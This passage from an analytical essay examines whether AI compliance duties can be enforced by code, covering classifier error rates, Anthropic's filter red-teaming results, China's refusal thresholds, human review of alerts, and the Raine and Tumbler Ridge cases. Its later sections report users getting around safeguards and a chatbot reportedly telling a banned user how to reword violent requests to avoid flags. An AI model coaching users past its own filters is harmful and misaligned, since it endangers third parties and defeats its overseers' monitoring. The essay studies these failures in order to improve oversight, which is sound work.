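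This approach has the most practical evidence of the three. On two company systems, checks against the criteria found every problem that a manual audit had found, eight in the chatbot and four in a marketing text generator. Checking the chatbot took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing failures that the software had flagged. The comparison can't reveal problems that both methods missed, and it doesn't test whether either was based on a correct reading of the Act. Paul and Nandy call three of the findings "penalty-triggering", but two of those concern high-risk duties that don't apply until December 2027.

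### Whether "reasonable" can become code

Even a rule that contains a number leaves a programmer with choices. A speed limit, for example, doesn't specify whether a long stretch of speeding is one offence or several hundred. Robohub's *We Robot conference 2* describes an experiment in which 52 programmers had to automate the enforcement of speed limits, using data from a drive. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, some of the programs issued no tickets for the journey, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

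Words such as "reasonable" are even harder to formalise. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that they resist formalisation by design. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the open texture of law, and it lets courts take account of context and changing norms. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) adds that code is always more specific and less flexible than the provision it encodes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who conclude that a provision requiring judgement needs a human decision-maker.

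The Wolfram paper places data protection among the areas of law that suit code. The claim holds for recorded consent but overstates how well data protection as a whole suits code, as a years-long dispute over the word "necessary" shows.

Paul and Nandy answer the objection well. A company that must meet a vague standard has to decide what the standard means anyway, and if it doesn't write the decision down, only an auditor knows it. A regulator can see a declared threshold of 92% and reject it. The missing condition for withdrawal supports their point, because anyone who knows the GDPR can spot the omission in a one-line formula, while the same gap in a trained classifier might go unnoticed for years.

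But the people affected by a rule rarely get to inspect it. A job applicant doesn't see the thresholds behind a ranking, and a customer doesn't see the shop's list of necessary data. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) discusses a theory that the most important test of code's legitimacy is whether people can contest it. Under this theory, designers must settle whether a coded rule is legitimate before they release it, because there is little room to reinterpret code afterwards. The shop can at least edit its policy file in minutes, but changing a rule doesn't help people already affected by the old version, such as a rejected job applicant.

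A pass rate also doesn't measure how serious the failures are. A system that passes 92% of its tests meets the threshold regardless of how it fails the other 8%, but whether its robustness is "appropriate" must depend on whether those failures are clumsy sentences or bad advice about a loan.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests a compromise, since even open-ended legal reasoning has parts that a machine can check. Software can check that a decision discusses two rights, though it can't decide how to balance them. The soft opt-in divides similarly. The shop's records show whether there was a sale and whether the customer had a chance to object, and software can look for the unsubscribe link. Only "similar products" requires judgement. A lawyer could list the clear cases, such as that a kettle buyer may get offers for descaler but not for garden furniture. The control could hold an unclear case,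 such as an offer for a coffee machine, until someone decides. Adding each decision to the list would reduce the number of emails that need human review.

This works because the shop sells a limited range of products and can delay a marketing email. A rule against misleading anxious customers about their refund rights is harder to check, because few replies are clear cases and no list could cover the rest. Model judges that agree with a checklist 70% of the time are a poor substitute for a lawyer. The shop could hold every doubtful reply for an employee to read, but this would keep customers waiting in the chat.

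## How accurate filters are and what their errors mean for compliance

The shop can look up a consent record exactly, but it needs a classifier to check replies against many rules about their content. Classifiers let some breaches through and flag some lawful outputs. Whether those errors defeat the fourth premise, that a control can be accurate enough, depends on how rare breaches are and what the law requires.

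### How an output classifier works

Most recent classifiers of this kind are language models that engineers have trained further to sort text instead of continuing it. This training requires examples of both lawful and forbidden text. To train *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open filter for users' requests, the company Astroware divided 46 written policies into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, it generated harmless counterparts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. For example, the counterpart to a request for help forging a bank letter might be a question about how to recognise a forged one. Without such pairs, a classifier tends to learn the vocabulary and block requests from fraud victims as well as fraudsters. A filter for outputs can use the same method, with replies in place of requests.

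The trained classifier scores each text, and the system blocks any text whose score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more breaches but also flags more lawful outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the filter resisted attacks. A company could instead set the threshold to achieve a chosen miss rate and accept the resulting false positives.

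A filter's score usually isn't a probability, though it may look like one, so blocking everything scored above 0.9 doesn't limit a company's errors to 10%. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as filters and found all of them overconfident. Rescaling each model's scores with a single number made them 2.8 to 6 times better calibrated but didn't change any decision.

### Judging a reply before it is finished

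Chatbots usually display a reply as the model writes it, token by token (a token is a word or part of one). A filter that waits for the full reply can check all of the text, but the customer sees nothing until the check is done.

*SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for the delay a filter adds. Its average test reply has 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, the reply takes 3.2 seconds. A single check at the end adds only 36 milliseconds, but the customer sees nothing until it is done. Pausing the model to check each piece adds 576 milliseconds. If the filter checks each piece while the model writes the next, the added delay is again 36 milliseconds, and the customer can start reading almost at once. This works only if the filter keeps up with the model. According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), when the model is faster than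 the filter, the text appears at roughly the filter's pace.

Accuracy is harder to preserve than speed. Two replies can share a harmless opening, though only one goes on to break the rule. Cunningham and colleagues explain that because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, ordinary training would push the score for that shared opening towards 0.5. They changed the training so that harmless openings count for little, and averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't stop a reply.

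The averaging matters because a single flag cuts off the rest of the reply, and each token is another chance for a false positive. If each of 160 tokens had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, the filter would interrupt 15% of lawful replies. Scores for neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but longer replies are still more likely to be interrupted.

A streaming filter can also react too late. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that in about 86% of cases, Alibaba's streaming filter raised its first flag within the sentence that human annotators had marked. When the text included the model's written reasoning, the filter detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in only about 67% of cases. A flag that comes one sentence late is no better than a miss if the rule prohibits disclosing a customer's address, but it may still prevent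 most of the harm if the rule prohibits giving long instructions for something dangerous.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a service produces 10 million outputs a day, of which 1 in 10,000 breaches a rule. That makes 1,000 breaches and 9,999,000 lawful outputs. A filter with a miss rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.5% catches 950 breaches and misses 50. It also flags 49,995 lawful outputs, so under 2% of its 50,945 alerts are for actual breaches.

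If π is the share of outputs that breach the rule, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of alerts that are real = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

If 1 in 100 outputs breached the rule, about 66% of the same filter's alerts would be correct. If only 1 in 10,000 did, the false positive rate would have to fall below about 0.01% for half of the alerts to be correct.

A second check that examines only the flagged outputs can reduce false alerts. For example, it might discard 99% of the false alerts while keeping 95% of the real ones.

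| | Filter alone | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches caught | 950 | 902 or 903 |
| Breaches missed | 50 | 97 or 98 |
| Lawful outputs flagged | 49,995 | 500 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1.9% | 64% |

The second check removes 99% of the false alerts but nearly doubles the misses. This check is also difficult, because the 49,995 false positives are the lawful outputs that the filter scored as most like breaches. A second copy of the same classifier would flag nearly all of them again.

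Cunningham and colleagues got better results by combining a text classifier with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. The probe's scores overlapped less with the text classifier's scores than a second text classifier's scores did. Only a company that runs the model can add a probe, so our shop would need its model's host to add one.

A designer can also catch some of the missed breaches by lowering the first stage's threshold, since a flag there only triggers a second check. In Anthropic's latest published system, the first-stage probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refuses about 0.05% of all traffic.

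### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures for filters on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first practical version of its filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in 5,000 conversations, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs aimed at requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Paid testers tried to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A strategy that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a serious vulnerability.

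| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Refusals on live traffic | Added computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate checks on input and output | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the request | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
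| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The large fall in computing cost removes one excuse for not checking every output. The fall in refusals is smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract gives a refusal rate of 0.05%, which the paper compares with the 0.38% from 2025, but in the paper's own tests the previous generation had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less often than the final one.

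The evidence on robustness is also limited. The final design's vulnerability rate was nearly four times lower than the previous generation's, but that rate is based on a single event. If both designs were equally strong, chance would produce a split at least that favourable about 15% of the time. The stronger evidence is that nobody got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions in about 1,700 hours of testing, whereas four strategies had done so against the previous generation. However, experts outside the paid programme found strategies that did so against the third design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

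These figures count successful strategies, not the share of breaches the filter missed. Weapons are also an easier subject for a filter, because few customers ask about anything close to them. Lawful and unlawful replies are much harder to tell apart when the rule concerns harassment or misleading financial advice. Even a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals a day in the worked example, and at most 1,000 of them could have stopped real breaches.

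The UK AI Security Institute found that every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Independent tests of open filters

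Most companies can't use Anthropic's internal filters on another firm's model, but anyone can download an open filter. Hu compared four open filters on the same test items, about half of them harmful. All four wrongly flagged fewer harmless items than the general-purpose models, which flagged 32.9% of them on average. But Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Many of ShieldGemma's misses fall outside its policy, which covers only four types of harm. A company that uses it to enforce a broader rule will still miss those harms.

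The general-purpose models varied even more. Llama 3.1 (8B) flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo 2 (7B) flagged 10% and missed 54%. These are small models from 2024, and newer ones should do better. The newest model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, still flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 19% of harmful ones.

A filter's accuracy on a public test may also be a poor guide to its accuracy on new material. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten open filters on 1,445 prompts. The best, Qwen3Guard, classified 85.3% correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 83.4% to 87.1%. It classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections correctly, but only 33.8% of those written for the study. Young suspects that the filters had seen the public prompts in training.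 That is plausible, but the new prompts were also deliberately subtle, so their difficulty may explain some of the drop. With only 145 new prompts, the lower figure is uncertain by about eight points either way, which is far too little to account for the 57-point difference.

The same filter can score very differently from one test to another. In Young's test, the Llama Guard models caught at most 21.8% of harmful prompts, so Llama Guard 3's miss rate was more than twice its rate in Hu's test. ShieldGemma missed half the harmful items in Hu's test, but the ShieldGemma models produced more false positives than misses in *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 filters on the requests, reasoning and replies of reasoning models. A miss rate therefore describes a filter on a particular set of texts at a particular threshold, and the shop can learn little from a vendor's figure of 5% about how the filter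 will perform with its own customers.

Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the tests. Astroware reports a false positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5% for the smaller version of HaloGuard 1.0. After reviewing the remaining failures, it concluded that most of the apparent misses were harmless requests with the wrong label. Astroware has an interest in that conclusion, but test labels can be unreliable. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, built a test from 17 regulatory sources in 13 language settings and kept only items on which at least four of five language models agreed. Human annotators agreed with the resulting labels only 81.6% of the time. A filter that matches 95% of such labels has learned how the labelling models interpret the rules, and a court may interpret them differently.

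### Results across languages

Filters often do worse outside English. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested eight filters on conversations in English and ten African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Zulu. They report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of alerts that are real with the share of breaches caught. Results for four of the filters were:

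| Filter | All in English | Conversation in an African language, rules in English | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI built to apply whatever written rules a company supplies, performed worse when the rules were translated as well as the texts, and the larger version declined more. A company serving Swahili speakers might therefore do better to keep its rules in English. The researchers machine-translated the texts into African languages and discarded poor translations, but remaining errors may explain part of the decline. PolyGuard's steady score is not very reassuring because it was low to begin with.

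The gap also exists in much more widely spoken languages. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), an output filter, misses 4.6% of harmful replies in English but 22.2% in Hindi, according to its developers. But *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. That study tested the models' own refusals, not separate filters, so it doesn't contradict the HaloGuard 2.0 results, but it does mean that a company has to measure each language instead of assuming which one is weakest.

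### China's pass marks

China has set numerical limits on acceptable error in the standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It supports the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, age discrimination and disclosure of trade secrets.

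The test, set out in an appendix, requires at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set covers permitted but sensitive subjects such as Chinese history, ethnicity and health. The tester draws at least 300 questions from each set. To comply, the model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. Like the transparency requirement of Ligatti and colleagues, the limit on wrongful refusals prevents a chatbot that refuses everything from passing.

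The main text adds that at least 90% of generated content must be free of all 31 risks, which testers check with at least 1,000 questions. It defines this content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a provider can't reach 90% by adding an output filter. The refusal thresholds also apply to the model. Other clauses cover runtime control, requiring providers to detect forbidden input with keywords, classifiers or other means, and to have enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. China's best-known figures therefore mostly measure the model, not the controls that the standard also requires around it.

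A test with 300 forbidden questions leaves considerable uncertainty about a model's true refusal rate. A model that refuses 285 of them scores 95% and passes, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 92% to 97%. A model with a true rate of 93% has about a 10% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 96% has about a 15% chance of failing. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is at least 95%, a model would have to refuse at least 292 of the 300 questions.

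These calculations generously assume that the assessment questions are a random sample of what users might ask. The standard suggests using a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If those questions overlap with the ones in the assessment, a high score may partly reflect memorised questions, as Young suspected of the open filters.

### What miss rate could count as compliance

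Under a duty of result, no miss rate above zero is enough, and a good filter can at most lead a regulator to be lenient. In the worked example, the filter alone lets through 50 breaches a day, or about 18,000 a year. Reducing that to one expected breach a year would require a miss rate of about 0.0003%. HaloGuard 2.0's 4.6% in English is more than 10,000 times higher. Proving such a low rate would also be impractical, because supporting it at 95% confidence would take about 1.1 million test breaches without a miss.

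The fourth premise's claim about accuracy therefore does not hold when a duty of result depends on a classifier's judgement, at least for a service of this size. It can still hold when the check is exact or the output is fixed, as with a consent record, a standard mark or a pre-approved answer.

A duty to take reasonable measures allows some misses, and China's standard shows that a regulator can state how many. EU law mostly doesn't. The test of "adequate" safeguards in the ban on fake intimate images, for example, refers to the state of the art and gives no rate. The acceptable rate should depend on how bad a miss is compared with a false positive, and Hu offers a simple formula for that:

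R = (1 − π)f + πλm

Here R is the expected loss per output, and λ is the number of false positives that are as bad as one miss. If λ is 1, the worked example's filter does more harm than good, because it wrongly flags about 53 lawful outputs for every breach it catches. Similarly, Hu found that with equal weights, OLMo 2 had the lowest expected loss of the general-purpose models when at most 5% of content was harmful, even though it misses more than half of harmful content. Equal weights are hard to reconcile with a duty to protect people, so anyone who sets a threshold under such a duty has to give misses more weight than false positives.

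The second check in the worked example spares about 1,040 lawful outputs for each extra breach it lets through. That trade-off is worthwhile for a rule against rude replies, but probably not for a rule against fake intimate images, unless the alerts go to people who couldn't review 50,000 a day anyway. A company should write down its λ so that a regulator can dispute it, as Paul and Nandy argue for thresholds. The choice of λ also matters to customers whose lawful requests the filter blocks.

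A company can't easily measure its filter's miss rate by reading live outputs. In the worked example, only 1 in about 199,000 of the outputs that pass the filter is a breach. Employees who read a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of finding even one. The company therefore needs test cases with known breaches, which should be new to the filter and resemble the company's own traffic.

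It should also report results separately for each language. If a tenth of the breaches on a service were in Hindi and the rest in English, HaloGuard 2.0's figures would give an overall miss rate of 6.4%. A regulator who saw only that number would not know that the filter misses more than one in five harmful replies in Hindi.

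## Whether people can step in after an alert

The filter in the worked example catches 950 of the day's 1,000 breaches. Unless it blocks them itself, it only produces alerts, and someone has to read each one, decide whether the breach is real and act while acting still helps. Under the fourth premise, a control must work in time as well as accurately. When a person has to respond, the number of alerts matters as much as the speed of the software.

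### What Article 14 expects of an overseer

In the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets the overseer stop it and override its results. The overseer must also be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

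Suppose the shop's ranking tool again puts every applicant over fifty at the bottom. The employee in charge has to notice the pattern, doubt the ranking and set it aside. The provider can build a clear display and an override button, but it can't make anyone use them. Article 26 requires the shop to choose an overseer with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a rate at which overseers must catch errors.

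*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for placing the awareness duty on providers, although automation bias also depends on the context in which people use the system. If a shop gives one employee 400 rankings to check by Friday, automation bias will occur however good the provider's warning is. The paper also predicts that the duty will be hard to enforce. This seems right, since a provider could point to a paragraph in the manual, and a regulator would struggle to prove that the overseer was unaware of the bias.

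### Before, during and after

"Human oversight" can mean approving an action before it happens, supervising a system while it runs, or reviewing what it did afterwards. The type of oversight greatly affects how soon a person can step in.

Only approval keeps an action from happening until a person has seen it. The shop's hold on large refunds works this way, as does the two-person check on biometric matches. Approval delays actions, but the shop can limit the work by choosing which refunds need it. If the agent proposes 300 refunds a day and each takes three minutes to check, approving all of them takes 15 hours. If only 20 exceed €200, approving those takes one hour.

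A chatbot can finish a typical reply in about three seconds, and nobody can read, judge and stop it in that time. An employee watching live chats can therefore only prevent the next reply or action. This helps when harm builds up over an hour of conversation, but not when a single reply discloses someone's address.

Human review comes too late to stop the output, but it can still protect the same user the next day. It can also catch problems that are visible only in retrospect. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that one message may seem harmless while a pattern across conversations is more worrying.

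### The arithmetic of attention

Reading the filter's 50,945 daily alerts at three minutes each would take 2,547 hours, or about 318 eight-hour shifts. Only 950 of those alerts are real breaches, so the company would spend 2.7 hours of reading per breach.

A reviewer who reads 160 alerts in a shift will find about three real ones. Dismissing all 160 unread would be right 98% of the time, so a company that scores its reviewers on accuracy would reward them for not looking. Even conscientious people miss rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

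Suppose the service has ten reviewers, who together can read 1,600 alerts a day. If they read alerts in order of arrival, they end the first day with a backlog that would take another month to clear, and the next day adds the same amount. The table compares some alternatives, assuming reviewers never make mistakes.

| Method | Alerts read per day | Real breaches found | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
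| Read everything | 50,945 | 950 | 318 |
| Random sample | 1,600 | about 30 | 10 |
| Ranking that puts half the real breaches in the first 1,600 | 1,600 | 475 | 10 |
| Second automatic check, then read what remains | about 1,400 | about 902 | 9 |

A random sample is a good way to measure the filter. From 1,600 alerts, the company could estimate that between 1.2% and 2.5% of all alerts are real breaches. But sampling is not a workable way to intervene, because it leaves about 920 of the real breaches unaddressed.

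Ranking the alerts gives far better results with the same ten people, if it works as well as the table assumes. The filter has already given the false alerts high scores, so the ranking must use other information, such as the severity of the possible harm or the history of the account. Nobody reads the lowest-ranked alerts, so the company should have its reviewers check a random sample of them. The second automatic check has a similar drawback, because nobody sees the real breaches that it discards.

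With automatic escalation, the software responds first and a person reviews the case later, if at all. Whether this is acceptable depends on the response. Showing a crisis-line number after every alert would give 49,995 people a message they don't need, which most would ignore. Suspending their accounts would be indefensible, and reporting them to the police would be worse. Software should therefore handle only the responses that do little damage when they are wrong, and people should decide on the rest.

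OpenAI describes a process for violent threats in which classifiers, blocklists and other tools flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read it in context. The staff dismiss the case, ban the account or pass the case on, and a small group of serious cases gets a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others. The description gives no figures for how many cases reach each stage or how long they wait there, and without them one can't judge whether the process is quick enough.

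### Experiments on overseers

Doubts about human oversight predate the AI Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argued that such policies can make faulty algorithms look legitimate, and that agencies should produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it. Walter (2023) similarly argued that lawmakers drafting the AI Act should use human overseers only where they have proved effective for the case at hand. The final Act mentions automation bias but does not require proof that human oversight is effective in each case.

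*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The recommendations came from either an AI designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. Participants were equally likely to follow the two AIs, so their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but not bias by nationality.

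It is less clear how much the participants relied on the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues reported in an earlier abstract that participants followed it in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased, while EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the study, wrote that they "largely ignored" it. Some agreement would have occurred without any advice, so the 55% figure doesn't show how much they relied on it. This uncertainty hardly matters for Article 14, because the participants failed to tell discriminatory advice from fair advice either way. If they were mostly following their own preferences, a warning about automation bias would address the wrong problem.

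Some people do defer to AI. *No Thoughts Just AI*, as summarised in OwnYourAI's *The Overreliance Trap*, describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases.

In the experiment in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), human monitors were less likely to adjust a recommendation with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did adjust large errors, they tended to make smaller changes. The presence of a monitor also made people more willing to use the automated recommendations, so oversight raised confidence in the system without providing the safeguard that would justify it.

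### When oversight works

Defenders of human oversight can reply that many of these studies test people who have little information and no stake in the outcome. People with training, enough time and real authority to refuse might do better. An article in The Parliament Magazine that is otherwise critical of oversight gives examples of success, including drivers who took over from self-driving cars and child welfare experts who corrected faulty algorithmic advice.

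There is good evidence from child welfare that people can step in. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused an algorithm to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also had their own information from the call and from county records. Having this information probably matters more than a general instruction to be sceptical, because an overseer who sees only the score has nothing to check it against.

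Preparation can help a little. In the résumé experiment, people who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotypes. Explanations are less promising. The Parliament Magazine article reports its own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it.

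The reply therefore works fairly well for the shop's ranking tool, because with 100 applicants an employee can read every CV, compare interview rates by age and refuse to use the ranking. The reply works less well for someone who has to read 160 alerts before the end of a shift.

A company can test its overseers by slipping known errors into their queue and counting how many they catch. If the filter catches 95% of breaches and reviewers recognise 60% of the breaches it flags, the two together catch 57%. A company that quoted only the filter's figure would greatly overstate its protection.

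### Flagged messages in the Raine lawsuit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages to ChatGPT for self-harm, 23 of them with a confidence score above 90%. It also alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that OpenAI never ended a conversation or began an emergency procedure.

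In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before using the product, that he had broken its terms by getting around the safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

If the figures in the complaint are correct, the software detected the danger and could have alerted someone at any point over several months. Any single flag might have been a false alert, even one with a high score, but hundreds of flags on one account are much stronger evidence than one flag on each of several hundred accounts. A review queue that ranks messages individually loses that information, while one that ranks accounts would probably have put this account near the top. A reviewer would not have needed to read all 377 messages, which would have taken about 19 hours at three minutes each.

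It is harder to settle what the reviewer should then have done. Shortly after the lawsuit began, OpenAI wrote that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. It has since introduced parental controls. Parents may now get a message when software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress in their teenager, but only if their accounts are linked. The legal question is still in dispute. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company on 1 December.

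### California's rule for companion chatbots

Under California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, an operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Under the protocol, the operator must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. It must also publish the protocol's details. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over a series of conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, such as a shop's refund agent.

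The law makes this escalation automatic, since nobody at the company has to read anything before the referral appears. That is understandable given how many people are involved. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. Reviewers spending three minutes on each person would have needed 7,500 eight-hour shifts a week.

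From 1 July 2027, operators must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous year and describe the protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, and the reports may not contain personal information.

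The public will therefore learn how often each company's software showed a referral and whether that number changed, but not how many people in crisis the software missed. Two companies could each report 10,000 referrals even if one detected nearly all of its users at risk and the other only a quarter. A rise in referrals could mean more distress, better detection or more false alerts. The law also doesn't require operators to report whether anyone called the hotline or what the chatbot wrote next.

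The Raine case shows how an annual count of crisis referrals could mislead. ChatGPT reportedly directed Adam to seek help at least 100 times. If each of those messages had included a crisis referral, one user whose condition was getting worse would have added at least 100 to the total. Counting users as well as referrals would partly solve this problem. People injured because an operator broke the law can also sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and a lawsuit can reveal the sequence of events, which can't be seen in an annual total.

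### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, before dying by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that automated software detected the ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that human reviewers considered both banning it and referring it to the police. They banned it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" required for a referral. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some of the safety staff had wanted to alert the police.

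The classifier raised the alert, and people read it and acted months before the shooting, but they chose the wrong response. A ban protects the company's service but does little to protect anyone from a person who may be planning violence, and this one didn't even keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI had software for recognising banned users who return, yet the company discovered a second account only after the shooter's name became public.

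Mark Follman of Mother Jones later reviewed large parts of the chat history. According to Vennavally-Rao's account of his reporting, the shooter told ChatGPT about the ban, and the chatbot explained how to word violent requests so that they would not trigger another flag. It sometimes refused requests but complied when the shooter reworded them. OpenAI has not answered Follman's question about whether its software ever flagged the second account.

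OpenAI has since changed its criteria so that a case can qualify for referral even if the user never mentions a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that if the company found the June 2025 account today, it would report it under the new protocol. She said some changes came months before the letter, but OpenAI didn't give Global News exact dates when asked. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police.

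British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in California in September. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province alleges a warning to the police could have prevented the attack. It also reports that more than 30 relatives and survivors have brought their own claims. Nobody can know what the police would have done with a report in June 2025. The province also has the benefit of hindsight, while the reviewers had to judge this account among all the others that discussed violence but led to no attack.

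A lower threshold would produce more referrals of both kinds. In March, the Canadian minister asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). The number of messages OpenAI flagged isn't public, but reviewing a year of alerts from the worked example's filter would take about 116,000 shifts. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues against lowering the threshold, partly because of the harm to privacy. He would require companies to publish their criteria and how many referrals they make, and would judge them by whether they followed their own process.

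### Canada's proposed crisis rule

Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, is not yet law. It would require large chatbot services to interrupt a conversation immediately when a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or seriously hurt someone else. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), the service would also have to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. The bill goes further than California's rule, which doesn't require an interruption or cover threats to others. It would also leave crisis services responsible for having enough staff to answer.

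The bill would not require companies to call the police, but they would have to describe any protocols they have for doing so and disclose how often they use them, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026). Geist proposed something similar. On 5 December the bill was still before a parliamentary committee, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) expected the committee to turn to amendments in the new year. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general has separately asked for a change to the Criminal Code.

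The crisis rule probably would not have helped in Tumbler Ridge. The duty to interrupt begins when a user expresses an intention, and the shooter reportedly got answers by calling the violence hypothetical, so a service that waited for a plain statement of intent would have let these conversations continue. Interrupting every hypothetical conversation about violence would affect many users with legitimate purposes, such as novelists.

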